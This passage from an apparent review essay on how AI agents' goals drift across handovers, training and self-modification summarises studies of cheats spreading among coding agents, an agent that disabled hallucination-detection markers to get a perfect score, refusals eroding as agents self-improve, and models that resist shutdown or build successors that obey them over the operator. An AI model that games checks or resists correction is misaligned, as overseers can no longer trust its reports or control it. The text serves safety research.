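If each handover has a 1% chance of losing a given clause, as in the earlier examples, and no later agent restores it, the clause survives 100 handovers with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. With a 0.1% chance of loss, the probability is 0.90. After eight handovers, the length of Liu's chains, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.99, so a short experiment can easily miss a difference that becomes large over 100 handovers.

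The calculation also assumes that every clause is equally likely to be lost. Suppose half the clauses survive each handover with probability 0.999 and the other half with probability 0.981, so the average is still 0.99. After 100 handovers, about 90% of the first half and 15% of the second remain. Overall, 53% of the clauses survive, which is more than the simple calculation gives, but most of the lost clauses are those that are easy to drop. A qualification about backups and test files is probably easier to drop than the instruction to maintain the code.

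### Cheating that spreads between teammates

Agents that work at the same time can also pick up behaviour from each other rather than from a parent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems that included a faulty test that correct code always failed. They could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. They were instructed not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete.

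Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labeled as accepted or rejected. After an accepted cheat appeared there, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one (59 of 172) cheated.

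In the opening round, when the record was empty and so held no examples of cheating, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, under which code that passes the visible tests counts as accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

How long the habit lasted depended on what the agent carried forward. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be chance. Notes seem to have had more influence in the overwork experiment, but the agents reading them only had to answer a survey, not break an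 explicit rule.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. The share of cheaters was 11% in the next round and 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Imitation may not explain all of this, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

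Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another 2026 study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

Copying between contemporaries makes a lineage harder to audit. An auditor who compares agents with their parents might blame the handovers for mismatches that arose afterwards, when the agents copied one another. Such copying can also spread changes much faster than inheritance, since one accepted cheat in a shared record can reach a whole team within a single generation.

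### When success decides what spreads

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers decide in advance which agent hands over to which. An agent that has lost its goal gets as many successors as one that has kept it, so the experiments can measure transmission but not selection. The researchers also supply the goals, which usually have a clear right answer at every step. A goal that a model acquired in training may be harder to dislodge, or may itself cause agents to drift from the supplied goal.

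In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. Their experiments included selection of messages, but not of agents. Agents met in pairs and exchanged messages, and between sessions they lost their conversation and kept only their files. The researchers followed each idea for up to ten meetings.

Some ideas kept spreading at the same rate while losing content. One started as a stance on AI rights, but in later meetings all that remained was the notion of a chain of minds that acknowledge one another. Counting the agents that carried the idea would have shown no decline.

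The researchers also had a model produce variants of the messages and kept those that spread best without losing their content over two meetings. Some of the resulting messages stayed mostly intact over all ten meetings, largely because agents copied them word for word. Others did well over two meetings but lost their content in longer chains. The researchers rewarded accurate copying directly, whereas in Avida selection for it emerged from competition.

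The spread was also easy to stop under these conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the messages entirely, and a short warning in an agent's instructions protected other models almost completely. Agents with a task to do were less susceptible than idle ones, often because they focused on the work and didn't pass the message on. In a simulated social network, the same selection procedure failed to produce a message that spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that any had been very successful.

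## Experiments on goals passed on through training and redesign

An auditor can read a handover note and notice that a rule is missing. Changes are harder to spot when a parent agent trains its successor on thousands of examples, because the examples can pass on a trait without mentioning it. Agents that edit their own code, memory and tools can also lose a rule over generations, even if no single edit looks like a change of goal.

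### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats. It then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The student is a copy of the same model without the cat prompt. After the researchers fine-tune it on the remaining lists, it often names the cat as its favourite animal.

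*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that traits can also pass through computer code and written reasoning. However, Cloud's group mostly found no transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. If the lists had contained a message about cats that any model could read, those students should have picked it up too.

Cloud's group traces the effect to the shared starting point. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount *a*, which gives it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *Ja*, where the matrix *J* describes how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by *ηJᵀJa*, where *η* is the step size. Multiplying this by *a* shows whether the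 student has moved in the teacher's direction:

*aᵀ*(*ηJᵀJa*) = *η*|*Ja*|² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, can't move the student away from the teacher. It moves the student closer if the trait affects the output at all. This guarantee doesn't apply to a student with different weights, because its *J* is different.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theory assumes a single step from the shared weights. The theory also doesn't predict how large the effect will be. A teacher with only a system prompt has no weight change *a*, so the calculation applies to it only by analogy.

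Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. They trained many students on number lists from teachers biased towards an animal, and control students on lists from unbiased models. They then counted the students that favoured their teacher's animal more strongly than any control did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
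|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same initial weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Tang and colleagues found transfer in every combination they tried, though it was much stronger within the same model. Among OLMo models, sharing the initial weights gave no clear advantage over sharing only the training data. These are small models, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

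The feature of the data that carries the preference also seems to vary. When Cloud's group shuffled the numbers across a teacher's answers, transfer in GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply, which suggests that order and context mattered. Tang and colleagues instead drew each number at random, preserving only how often the teacher began a list with it. These artificial lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

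### Does the effect depend on the training method?

Many developers fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many independent directions the change can take. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

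*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison but used the best learning rate for each rank. Transfer then fell steadily as rank rose, with no peak in the middle. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights had all been trained. Training all the weights could also transfer the preference, but it took far more data. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also found transfer under full training, using teachers whose internal activations the researchers had altered directly. Calling the effect an artifact therefore seems too strong, although LoRA makes it much easier to produce.

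Penalties that kept the student's weights close to the original also strengthened transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that such limits favour simple solutions, and that the simplest way to imitate the lists may be to adopt the preference behind them. If so, a developer who uses only a small update to keep a successor close to its parent could make the successor more likely to inherit a hidden trait.

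The preference often appears only under the system prompt used in the student's training. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt. Without it, the rate was 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

### Ten generations of training

Most of these experiments stop after one student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran three lineages for ten generations. They trained a copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 90 examples that favoured owls. This teacher wrote 30,000 number lists, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists that passed a filter. That student then wrote the lists for the next student, and so on. Only the first model in each lineage was trained on text about owls.

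The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to 20 test questions about animals. The first generation of students did so in 55.6% of their answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. From the first to the fifth generation, each generation kept on average about 86% of the previous one's rate, and after that about 93%. If the 93% continued, the rate would halve about every ten generations. Ten generations are too few to show whether the rate would fall to zero or level off.

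Vo and colleagues also measured how far a student's activations had shifted from the original model's, in the direction that the teachers of the other two lineages had shifted. By this measure, the tenth generation still had more than half of its teacher's shift.

With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the internal shift was still present on every question. When the researchers added these students' shifts to the original model's activations under the same empty prompt, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers at the strongest setting. Shifts from a lineage without an owl teacher had no such effect. An auditor who tested only behaviour under the empty prompt would have wrongly concluded that the trait was gone. No one has tested whether a student that never shows the trait can still pass it on.

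The three lineages weren't a random sample, since Vo and colleagues chose two of them because the filter kept most of the teacher's answers. In another lineage, whose teacher wrote mostly words, little data passed the filter and the trait didn't spread. Each generation started from the original model. If each successor started from its parent's weights instead, a lineage might lose a trait more slowly, or strengthen it.

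The founder of the coding agents might pass on some of its caution about customer data in this way, even through maintenance records that contain no reference to it. Relying on this would be unwise because these experiments mostly concern simple preferences, which may be easier to transfer than a prohibition with a precise scope. A loose reading of the rule could also spread through the same records, and removing every visible breach from them might not stop it.

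### Agents that rewrite their own code

A lineage can also change its behaviour while every generation uses the same weights. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a population of coding agents that edit the code around a fixed language model, including their tools and their procedure for working through a task. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which requires proof that a change is an improvement, these agents need good test results.

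The population starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs, and a language model proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

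An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. As a simplified example, suppose the chance is proportional to the score divided by one plus the number of children. An agent that scores 40% and has four children gets a weight of 8, while an agent that scores 30% and has none gets 30, so the weaker agent is almost four times as likely to be the next parent. Favoring agents with fewer children gives unusual designs time to prove useful, and the best agent's line of descent included two drops in score.

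After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A version without the archive and one in which a fixed agent made all the changes both did worse. The improvements carried over to another model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the run, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

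These scores measure only programming ability. Zhang and colleagues saw no harmful behaviour in the agents, which worked in isolated environments with time limits. But an agent's programming score would not have shown whether it had lost a rule like the customer-data rule.

The reward-hacking descendant mentioned earlier, which removed the markers for detecting made-up tool use, came from a separate run. The underlying model sometimes falsely claimed to have run a test and even invented the results. To detect this, the agent's code inserted markers whenever it really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points per task, one for avoiding such imitations and one for using tools in every call to the model.

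One descendant partly solved the problem and averaged 1.67 over three tasks. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, because its parent had replaced the markers with a different record format and the checking code could no longer find any imitations. The agents were told not to change the markers, and they couldn't see the checking code. Zhang and colleagues report that such cheating was more frequent when agents could see the code.

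A comment in the edited code describes the new format as "structured", so the change could look like routine cleanup. The edit alone doesn't show whether the model meant to deceive anyone. Either way, a perfect score makes an agent more likely to be selected as a parent.

Later systems extend this approach. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its descendants are as a group. This criterion resembles Harris's lineage exponent, but the system still selects for whatever the test measures. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents couldn't edit the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the 2026 system Hyperagents also lets agents edit their own self-modification procedure. If that procedure contains a safety check, a descendant could weaken the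 check for all later generations.

*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) distinguishes safeguards that restrict which changes an agent can make from those that test changes afterwards. In the marker case, the testing safeguard failed. The agents could not have made this particular edit if the code that inserted the markers had been in a file they couldn't write to.

### Safety lost while agents improve

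In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they improve at ordinary tasks. They examined changes to the model's weights and to the agent's memory, tools and workflow (how it orders and combines steps).

To test changes to weights, they used models that write their own training problems. Safety fell in every model they compared, and in a 200-step training run it declined gradually. After learning to operate a computer, one agent no longer refused harmful requests or avoided phishing sites. The training data contained nothing openly harmful. An extra round of safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

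For memory, a coding agent worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. For workflow, an automatic search rearranged an agent's steps to improve its programming score. The researchers then gave both agents requests for harmful code:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a warning in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
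| Memory | Produced working harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused the request | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced working harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The warnings, which told the agents to treat memories as references rather than rules or to consider safety when combining answers, restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. The agent had no memory in the "before" test, so some of the decline in its refusals might come from adding any long text to its instructions.

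Memory could also change behaviour suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent remained stable for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it was treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety had fallen sharply. In another test, a medical agent whose memories linked reassurance to good ratings told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. In such cases, the instruction to treat memories as references reduced unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4% on average.

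The tool experiments, by contrast, have no "before" figure, so their results show a weakness that newly created agents may already have, rather than a loss over generations. Agents that wrote tools for one task and reused them in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records without removing ages and postcodes, which can also identify people. The agents were also poor at spotting malicious code in public software. The best model rejected 7.3% of the infected projects, and 69% when explicitly told to check for danger.

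As in Avida, both neglect and selection against a function may have contributed to these results. The training methods rewarded problem-solving and gave the models no practice in refusing, so their refusals could weaken through neglect. In the workflow experiment, the final arrangement produced three answers and chose among them, and it sometimes picked a detailed harmful answer over a harmless simulation. Favoring more complete work presumably helped on programming tasks, but here it directly reduced safety.

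### Can an isolated society of agents stay safe?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that a society of agents can't continuously self-evolve, remain completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged at the same time. The paper treats safety as information about human values, and concludes that a closed system inevitably loses this information as its agents learn from one another.

A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, supports part of this. If each generation learns about human values only from the generation before it, it can't have more information about them than that generation had.

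A one-bit rule shows how the loss can happen. Suppose people are equally likely to want the strict or the loose reading of the customer-data rule, and the founder knows which they want. If each handover has a 1% chance of switching the stored reading, the chance that it is correct after *n* generations is (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2. The information it gives about what people want, where one bit is complete knowledge and zero is none, falls from one bit in the founder to 0.92 bits after one generation, 0.56 after ten, and about 0.01 after a hundred.

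With no switching errors, however, the agents keep the full bit forever. The theorem therefore allows decay but doesn't make it inevitable. Decay is inevitable only if every round of self-evolution also loses some information about the rule. For example, an isolated society could improve its tools and methods while copying a file of rules exactly and consulting it before each decision. If "continuous self-evolution" means that every part of the agents must keep changing, this society doesn't qualify, but then the conclusion follows almost directly from the definition.

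An agent can also have the information and fail to act on it. In the simulated investment firm, several models adopted their predecessor's drift from the original goal even though that goal was still in their instructions. A society could likewise become unsafe while keeping a perfect copy of its rules.

Contact with the outside world doesn't guarantee safety either. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine were scored on a test that people had written, and one descendant still earned a perfect score without solving the problem. Isolated agents, however, can't learn anything new about what people want. If a new situation exposes a gap in the customer-data rule, the agents can reason about the founder's instructions, but they can't ask the company's staff what they meant.

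### What models choose for their successors

In the experiments so far, goals changed as a side effect of training or selection. Hao and Ho instead asked models to make deliberate choices about a successor (*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, 2026). By Omohundro's argument, a capable agent will want its successor to share its goal. Hao and Ho tested whether the choice also depends on what the model means by "I".

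They trained five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B-it, to give one of five answers:

- **Weights:** "I" means one exact set of parameters, wherever it runs.
- **Instance:** "I" means this running process and its current context.
- **Family:** "I" means the whole model series, including its successors.
- **Goal:** "I" means the objective the model pursues, whatever that is.
- **Preference:** "I" means the model's stable preferences, whatever those are.

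This produced 25 variants, each trained on 1,200 short dialogues that explained what "I" refers to and when that thing ends. Another model checked that the dialogues expressed no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

The variants still became more protective of whatever they identified with. When a maintainer proposed ending it, Instance variants objected 52 percentage points more often than the untrained models, and Weights variants 45 points more often. Goal variants had the smallest increase, at 8 points. Most variants also became more willing to accept changes to things they didn't identify with.

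Four of the five definitions allow a model to exist in several places at once, and this changed how the variants responded to shutdown. Untrained models approved being replaced by an identical copy in 47% of answers. The Weights, Family, Goal and Preference variants approved it in 74% to 95%, but they were usually less willing than untrained models to be replaced by an unrelated system. They also approved making an extra copy of themselves with no practical benefit in 42% to 53% of answers, compared with 15% for untrained models. A company might therefore find it easier to shut down a single instance of such a model but harder to end its lineage.

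In the main successor test, the model had developed a more capable system and was about to be retired. It could train the successor as a continuation of itself, as a system that obeys the retired model and its backup over the operator, or as an independent system that follows the operator.

| Variant | Continuation of the model | Obeys the old model first | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
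| Untrained | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Instance | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preference | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The successor would have new weights and run as a new process, so it couldn't preserve what the Weights and Instance variants identified with. It could belong to the same family or share the old model's goal or preferences, and the variants that identified with those often chose continuation. Hao and Ho conclude that developers can't assume such models will build their successors as instructed.

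A successor that continued the coding agents would preserve the founder's rule only if they still had it. If they had already drifted to the loose reading, the successor would preserve that error and make it harder for the company to correct.

Another test let models adjust the training data that would shape their successor's idea of "I". The variants increased the share of their own view in 67% to 88% of answers. Untrained models also changed the mix in 67% of answers, so the willingness to adjust it wasn't new. The training changed which view the models favoured.

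Hao and Ho tested whether variants wanted to spread their view or preserve what they identified with. The Family, Goal and Preference variants almost always chose a successor that kept their family, goal or preferences. In 2% to 3% of answers, they instead chose a successor that was given a different family, goal or set of preferences and trained to identify with it. Untrained models, asked about their preferences, also chose to preserve them in about 98% of answers.

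That last figure seems to conflict with the 96% of answers in which untrained models handed their successor to the operator, but the two tests offered different options. The second asked which preferences the successor should have and whether it should identify with them, and none of the four choices was simply to follow the operator. Forced choices like these can make a model look obedient or self-preserving depending on which options the researchers include.

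The evidence has other limits. Each variant had only one training run, with a single random seed, on a small set of similar dialogues, and it is unknown whether the effects would survive further training. The percentages are averages over five models, and another language model classified the answers. No model had tools or built anything, so the results cover only their answers about hypothetical choices. A stronger test would give the models control of a real training run and examine the resulting successor.

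## Protecting the stored goal from copying errors

An agent that wants its successor to share its goal can avoid the side effects of training by copying itself exactly. It can protect the stored goal from copying errors because engineers have known since the 1950s how to get accurate results from unreliable hardware, and a computer can now check a copy of a large model in minutes.

### Redundancy and error-correcting codes

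Stored information decays if nothing repairs it. Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) gives the example of a one-bit memory that sometimes flips, which decays just like the one-bit rule in the isolated society of agents. If the bit has a 1% chance of flipping in each cycle, it is correct only 57% of the time after 100 cycles, close to the 50% expected by chance.

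His simplest remedy was to run three copies of a machine and take the majority result. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the copies fail independently, then at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The device that counts the votes can also fail, with probability ε, so the final result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the voting device fails 1% of the time (ε = 1%), one vote reduces an error rate of 10% to 3.7%, a second round reduces it to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it close to 1%. If the device fails more than one time in six, repeated voting only pushes the error rate towards 50%.

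Voting can't make the result more reliable than the device that takes the final vote. Von Neumann got past this limit by sending each signal along a bundle of parallel lines. The signal counted as a yes if at least 93% of the lines carried it, and as a no if at most 7% did. With parts that failed once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctioned about 3% of the time, and a bundle of 20,000 did so less than once in 10¹⁸ operations. He considered duplication on that scale impractical with the technology of 1952.

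An error-correcting code can protect a file with much less extra storage than full copies require. It adds check bits that a computer can use to find and reverse errors. In a code that Richard Hamming published in 1950, three check bits protect four bits of data. Each check bit covers a different set of three data bits and makes the number of ones in its group even. If any one of the seven bits flips, at least one group will have an odd number of ones, and the combination of odd groups shows which bit flipped. This code adds 75% to the storage needed, while keeping three copies adds 200%.

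Forethought's *AGI and Lock-In*, first posted in 2022 by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites a theorem that error-correcting codes can make errors as rare as desired in long enough messages, using a small constant factor of extra bits. The best codes now come close to the theoretical limit.

These results assume that errors are largely independent. Von Neumann admitted that his version of this assumption was unrealistic, since a part's failure rate may change with its age or surroundings. A fire in a data centre can also destroy every copy there at once, which no error-correcting code can repair.

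### Copying from a parent or from a master

A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10¹² bits. If copying gets one bit in 10¹⁵ wrong, a copy contains 0.008 errors on average and is perfect about 99.2% of the time. If each generation copies its parent without checking, the chance of an error-free copy falls below one half at generation 87 and is e^(−0.8), or about 45%, at generation 100.

If every generation instead copies one archived master, the hundredth copy is as likely to be perfect as the first. Both methods introduce about 0.8 errors per hundred copies, but a copy made from the master doesn't inherit another copy's errors. Von Neumann noticed a problem similar to inherited errors in circuits that feed their output back into their input, where a machine "remembers its mistakes" and repeats them.

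A hash check can catch the remaining errors. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string. The chance that a random error leaves the hash unchanged is about one in 10⁷⁷. Any later generation can therefore check whether its file matches the founder's by comparing hashes, without needing the founder's file itself.

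| Method | Chance that generation 100 has a perfect copy |
|---|---|
| Copy the parent, no check | 45% |
| Copy an archived master, no check | 99.2% |
| Copy the parent, check against the founder's hash, repeat if it fails | Practically 100% |

The hash check adds little work. About eight transfers in a thousand fail and have to be repeated, so a hundred generations need roughly one extra transfer. Computing the hash takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second.

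Each agent has to check its stored goal against the founder's hash. If an error enters a parent's storage after the parent's own check, and the parent then computes a new hash for its successor, that hash will match the damaged goal and the successor's copy will pass.

A hash also can't protect against someone who replaces both the file and the hash, but a digital signature can. The software company in the running example could sign the founder's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key could verify the signature. An agent that removed the customer-data rule could compute a new hash but couldn't sign it. Unlike the percent sign that the CAP virus used to recognise its own macros, the signature would no longer match if the content changed. However, it proves only that the company approved the file, not that the file is good.

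A check detects damage but doesn't repair it. If a parent's only copy of the goal is damaged, all its successors will fail the check, and its line will end unless it can get an intact copy elsewhere. The check thus makes fatal a change that the lineage would otherwise have inherited, such as an altered D in von Neumann's self-reproducing machine.

An archived master needs maintenance too. Gács (1986) makes the same point about information in a running computation, which decays unless something actively maintains it. Suppose a company keeps three archived copies, each with an independent 1% chance of damage per year. If nobody inspects them, the chance that all three are damaged after a century is about 25%. If someone checks them every year and replaces any damaged copy from an intact one, the chance of losing all three over that century is about 0.01%.

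Copying from a master also means that successors don't inherit anything earlier generations learned unless someone adds it to the master. A mistake in such an update reaches every later copy.

### Replicators that can't pass on changes

In the 1990s, nanotechnology researchers worried that molecular machines might copy themselves out of control, so they looked for designs in which a replicator couldn't pass on a change. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes Merkle's 1992 proposal to keep the instructions outside the replicators. One large computer would work out what to do and broadcast simple commands to tiny builders. Merkle called the builders "gutless wonders" because they could barely interpret a command such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left.

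In von Neumann's terms, each builder has a constructor but no chain of instructions. A builder with a damaged arm may make a faulty neighbour, but that neighbour takes its instructions from the broadcast, so the design can't mutate in the builders. Replication also stops when the broadcast does. Freitas and Merkle compare this with living cells, whose protein-making machinery follows messenger molecules from the nucleus. In one experiment, blocking the messenger molecules for a single protein cut its production by 98%.

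The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, recommended that replicators that need to carry their own description encrypt it, so that any copying error randomises it. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the institute's guidelines, list this rule. With suitable encryption, every part of the readable text depends on every stored bit, so a single error produces nonsense and the machine can't build a working successor. Encryption alone doesn't guarantee this. With some common methods, flipping one stored bit flips only one bit of the readable text, and a lineage could inherit such a small change.

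The guidelines aim to make the description brittle, so that any random change stops it from working. Freitas and Merkle quote Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that "error tolerance is the root of all evolvability", and Tierra's programs and the Word macro viruses are examples of such tolerance.

Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, combines the two ideas in a machine that has no instructions of its own and receives encrypted ones. He also cites a 2004 paper in which Eric Drexler and Chris Phoenix argue that molecular manufacturing doesn't need general-purpose replicators that gather their own energy. They argue that a factory of specialised tools would be enough, and that a tool removed from it would be harmless. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could bypass most such controls.

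These designs suit AI agents poorly because the agents can store and edit instructions themselves. A company could have every new coding agent read its instructions from a central server, but agents that also leave notes for their successors can pass on changes through those notes. If the instructions are encrypted, an agent that can decrypt them and has the key to encrypt them again can edit them in between. A signature would help only if something outside the agent blocked unsigned instructions from running.

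### Probes and lock-in

Distance limits the broadcast method. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech Part 3* suggests sending replicators in the solar system their "genetic" information from Earth. Signals take hours at most to reach the planets, but a machine 200 light years away would wait 400 years for the answer to a question, so it would have to carry its own description.

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that a lineage of self-copying space probes would break down because of errors in their parts. A slightly inaccurate tool makes a slightly less accurate one, and after many generations the machines can't build a working probe. Kowald assumes that not a single bit in the probes' computers changes, so his argument doesn't depend on errors in the stored description. He wants to explain why no alien probes seem to have reached our solar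 system, although even slow ones could cross the galaxy in a few million years.

In Kowald's simple model of self-replicating probes, each generation has 95% of its parent's function, and replication stops after 45 generations, when function falls to 10%. With stars five light years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light years. Their spread also slows, because degraded probes take longer to build a successor. The first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000.

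This model has no quality control, so the probes eventually fail however small the loss. The outcome can change if each parent restores some of its successor's missing function. If a parent in perfect order restores 10% of it, and a worn one proportionally less, function settles at about 53% and the lineage can continue indefinitely. If a perfect parent restores only 5%, function keeps falling and reaches the 10% limit after roughly 190 generations. Kowald describes the same two outcomes for the machinery that makes proteins in cells, and says that living cells normally remain stable.

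He accepts that engineers could also build a probe on the safe side, but thinks they never would. Quality control takes time and extra machinery, and people who live for a century or even a few millennia want results from nearby stars soon, so they would choose faster probes that eventually fail. This is the weakest step because it has to hold for every civilisation, and a single one that valued accuracy could fill the galaxy. An AI that doesn't age would also have less reason to hurry.

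Forethought considers an institution that runs on artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the mental work that people can), wants to keep its goals for as long as possible, and can afford to. The institution uses error correction, stores everything in many places, and replaces any damaged copy, so only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy the information. Forethought thinks that even colonies in different galaxies could stay true to the original goals and settle any differences by a procedure they had all stored in advance.

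The two arguments can both be right because they concern different things. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) distinguishes errors in information, which codes can correct, from physical errors, which require measurement, feedback and testing. A probe could preserve its goal perfectly and still be unable to build a successor. Forethought's institution needs a steady supply of working hardware, which a lone probe might not have. In Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), a practitioner suspects that the main obstacles are making every material without supplies from home and keeping parts usable on journeys of 10,000 years or more.

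Forethought makes a better case than Kowald about copying goals as data. Checking a copied file takes a few minutes, whereas Kowald assumes that accuracy substantially slows reproduction. Coding agents also run on computers made in factories that measure their products against outside standards, so one agent's errors don't make the next agent's computer worse.

### Why an exact copy is not enough

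Error correction restores the stored symbols, but Forethought points out that it can't prevent changes that result from processing data correctly. An agent that works in the world has to learn new facts and adjust its habits, and its goal may not be separate from what it adjusts. Most goals also depend on other concepts. If an agent revises its idea of what a customer is, the meaning of the customer-data rule changes too, even though every bit was copied correctly.

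A code can repair a flipped bit because the correct value is definite. *Increasingly bizarre typos?* notes that for a humanlike mind it is unclear what would count as an error in the first place. A hash check is therefore informative about some successors and useless for others:

| Successor | Result of a hash check | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy in a new environment | Passes | Whether the same goal now leads to different behaviour |
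| Same instructions, different model | Instructions pass | Whether the new model reads them the same way |
| Retrained model | Weights fail | Whether training changed the goal or only a skill |
| New architecture | Weights fail | Everything, since the old weights have no counterpart |

A more tolerant comparison wouldn't help with the retrained model, because the number of changed bits doesn't measure the change in the goal. Training that makes the agent better at programming may change every weight slightly, while a small, targeted change may remove a refusal. The company could copy the training data and procedure exactly, but the experiments on subliminal learning and on agents that became less safe as they improved show that harmless-looking data can have unwanted effects.

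An institution could try to avoid the problem by keeping everything else constant. Forethought describes an extreme case in which an institution that fears any drift halts technological progress and refuses to examine new philosophical ideas. It would then rarely have to apply its stored goals to a situation that nobody had considered. A software company can't do this, because its agents exist to change the code they work on.

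### What a behaviour check could add

A hash can't show how a retrained successor will behave, so the company would have to test it. It could give the successor and an archived copy of the founder the same thousand jobs involving customer data and compare the results. This test works however the successor is built. It requires an exact copy of the founder, so hashes and redundant storage are still useful for preserving that copy.

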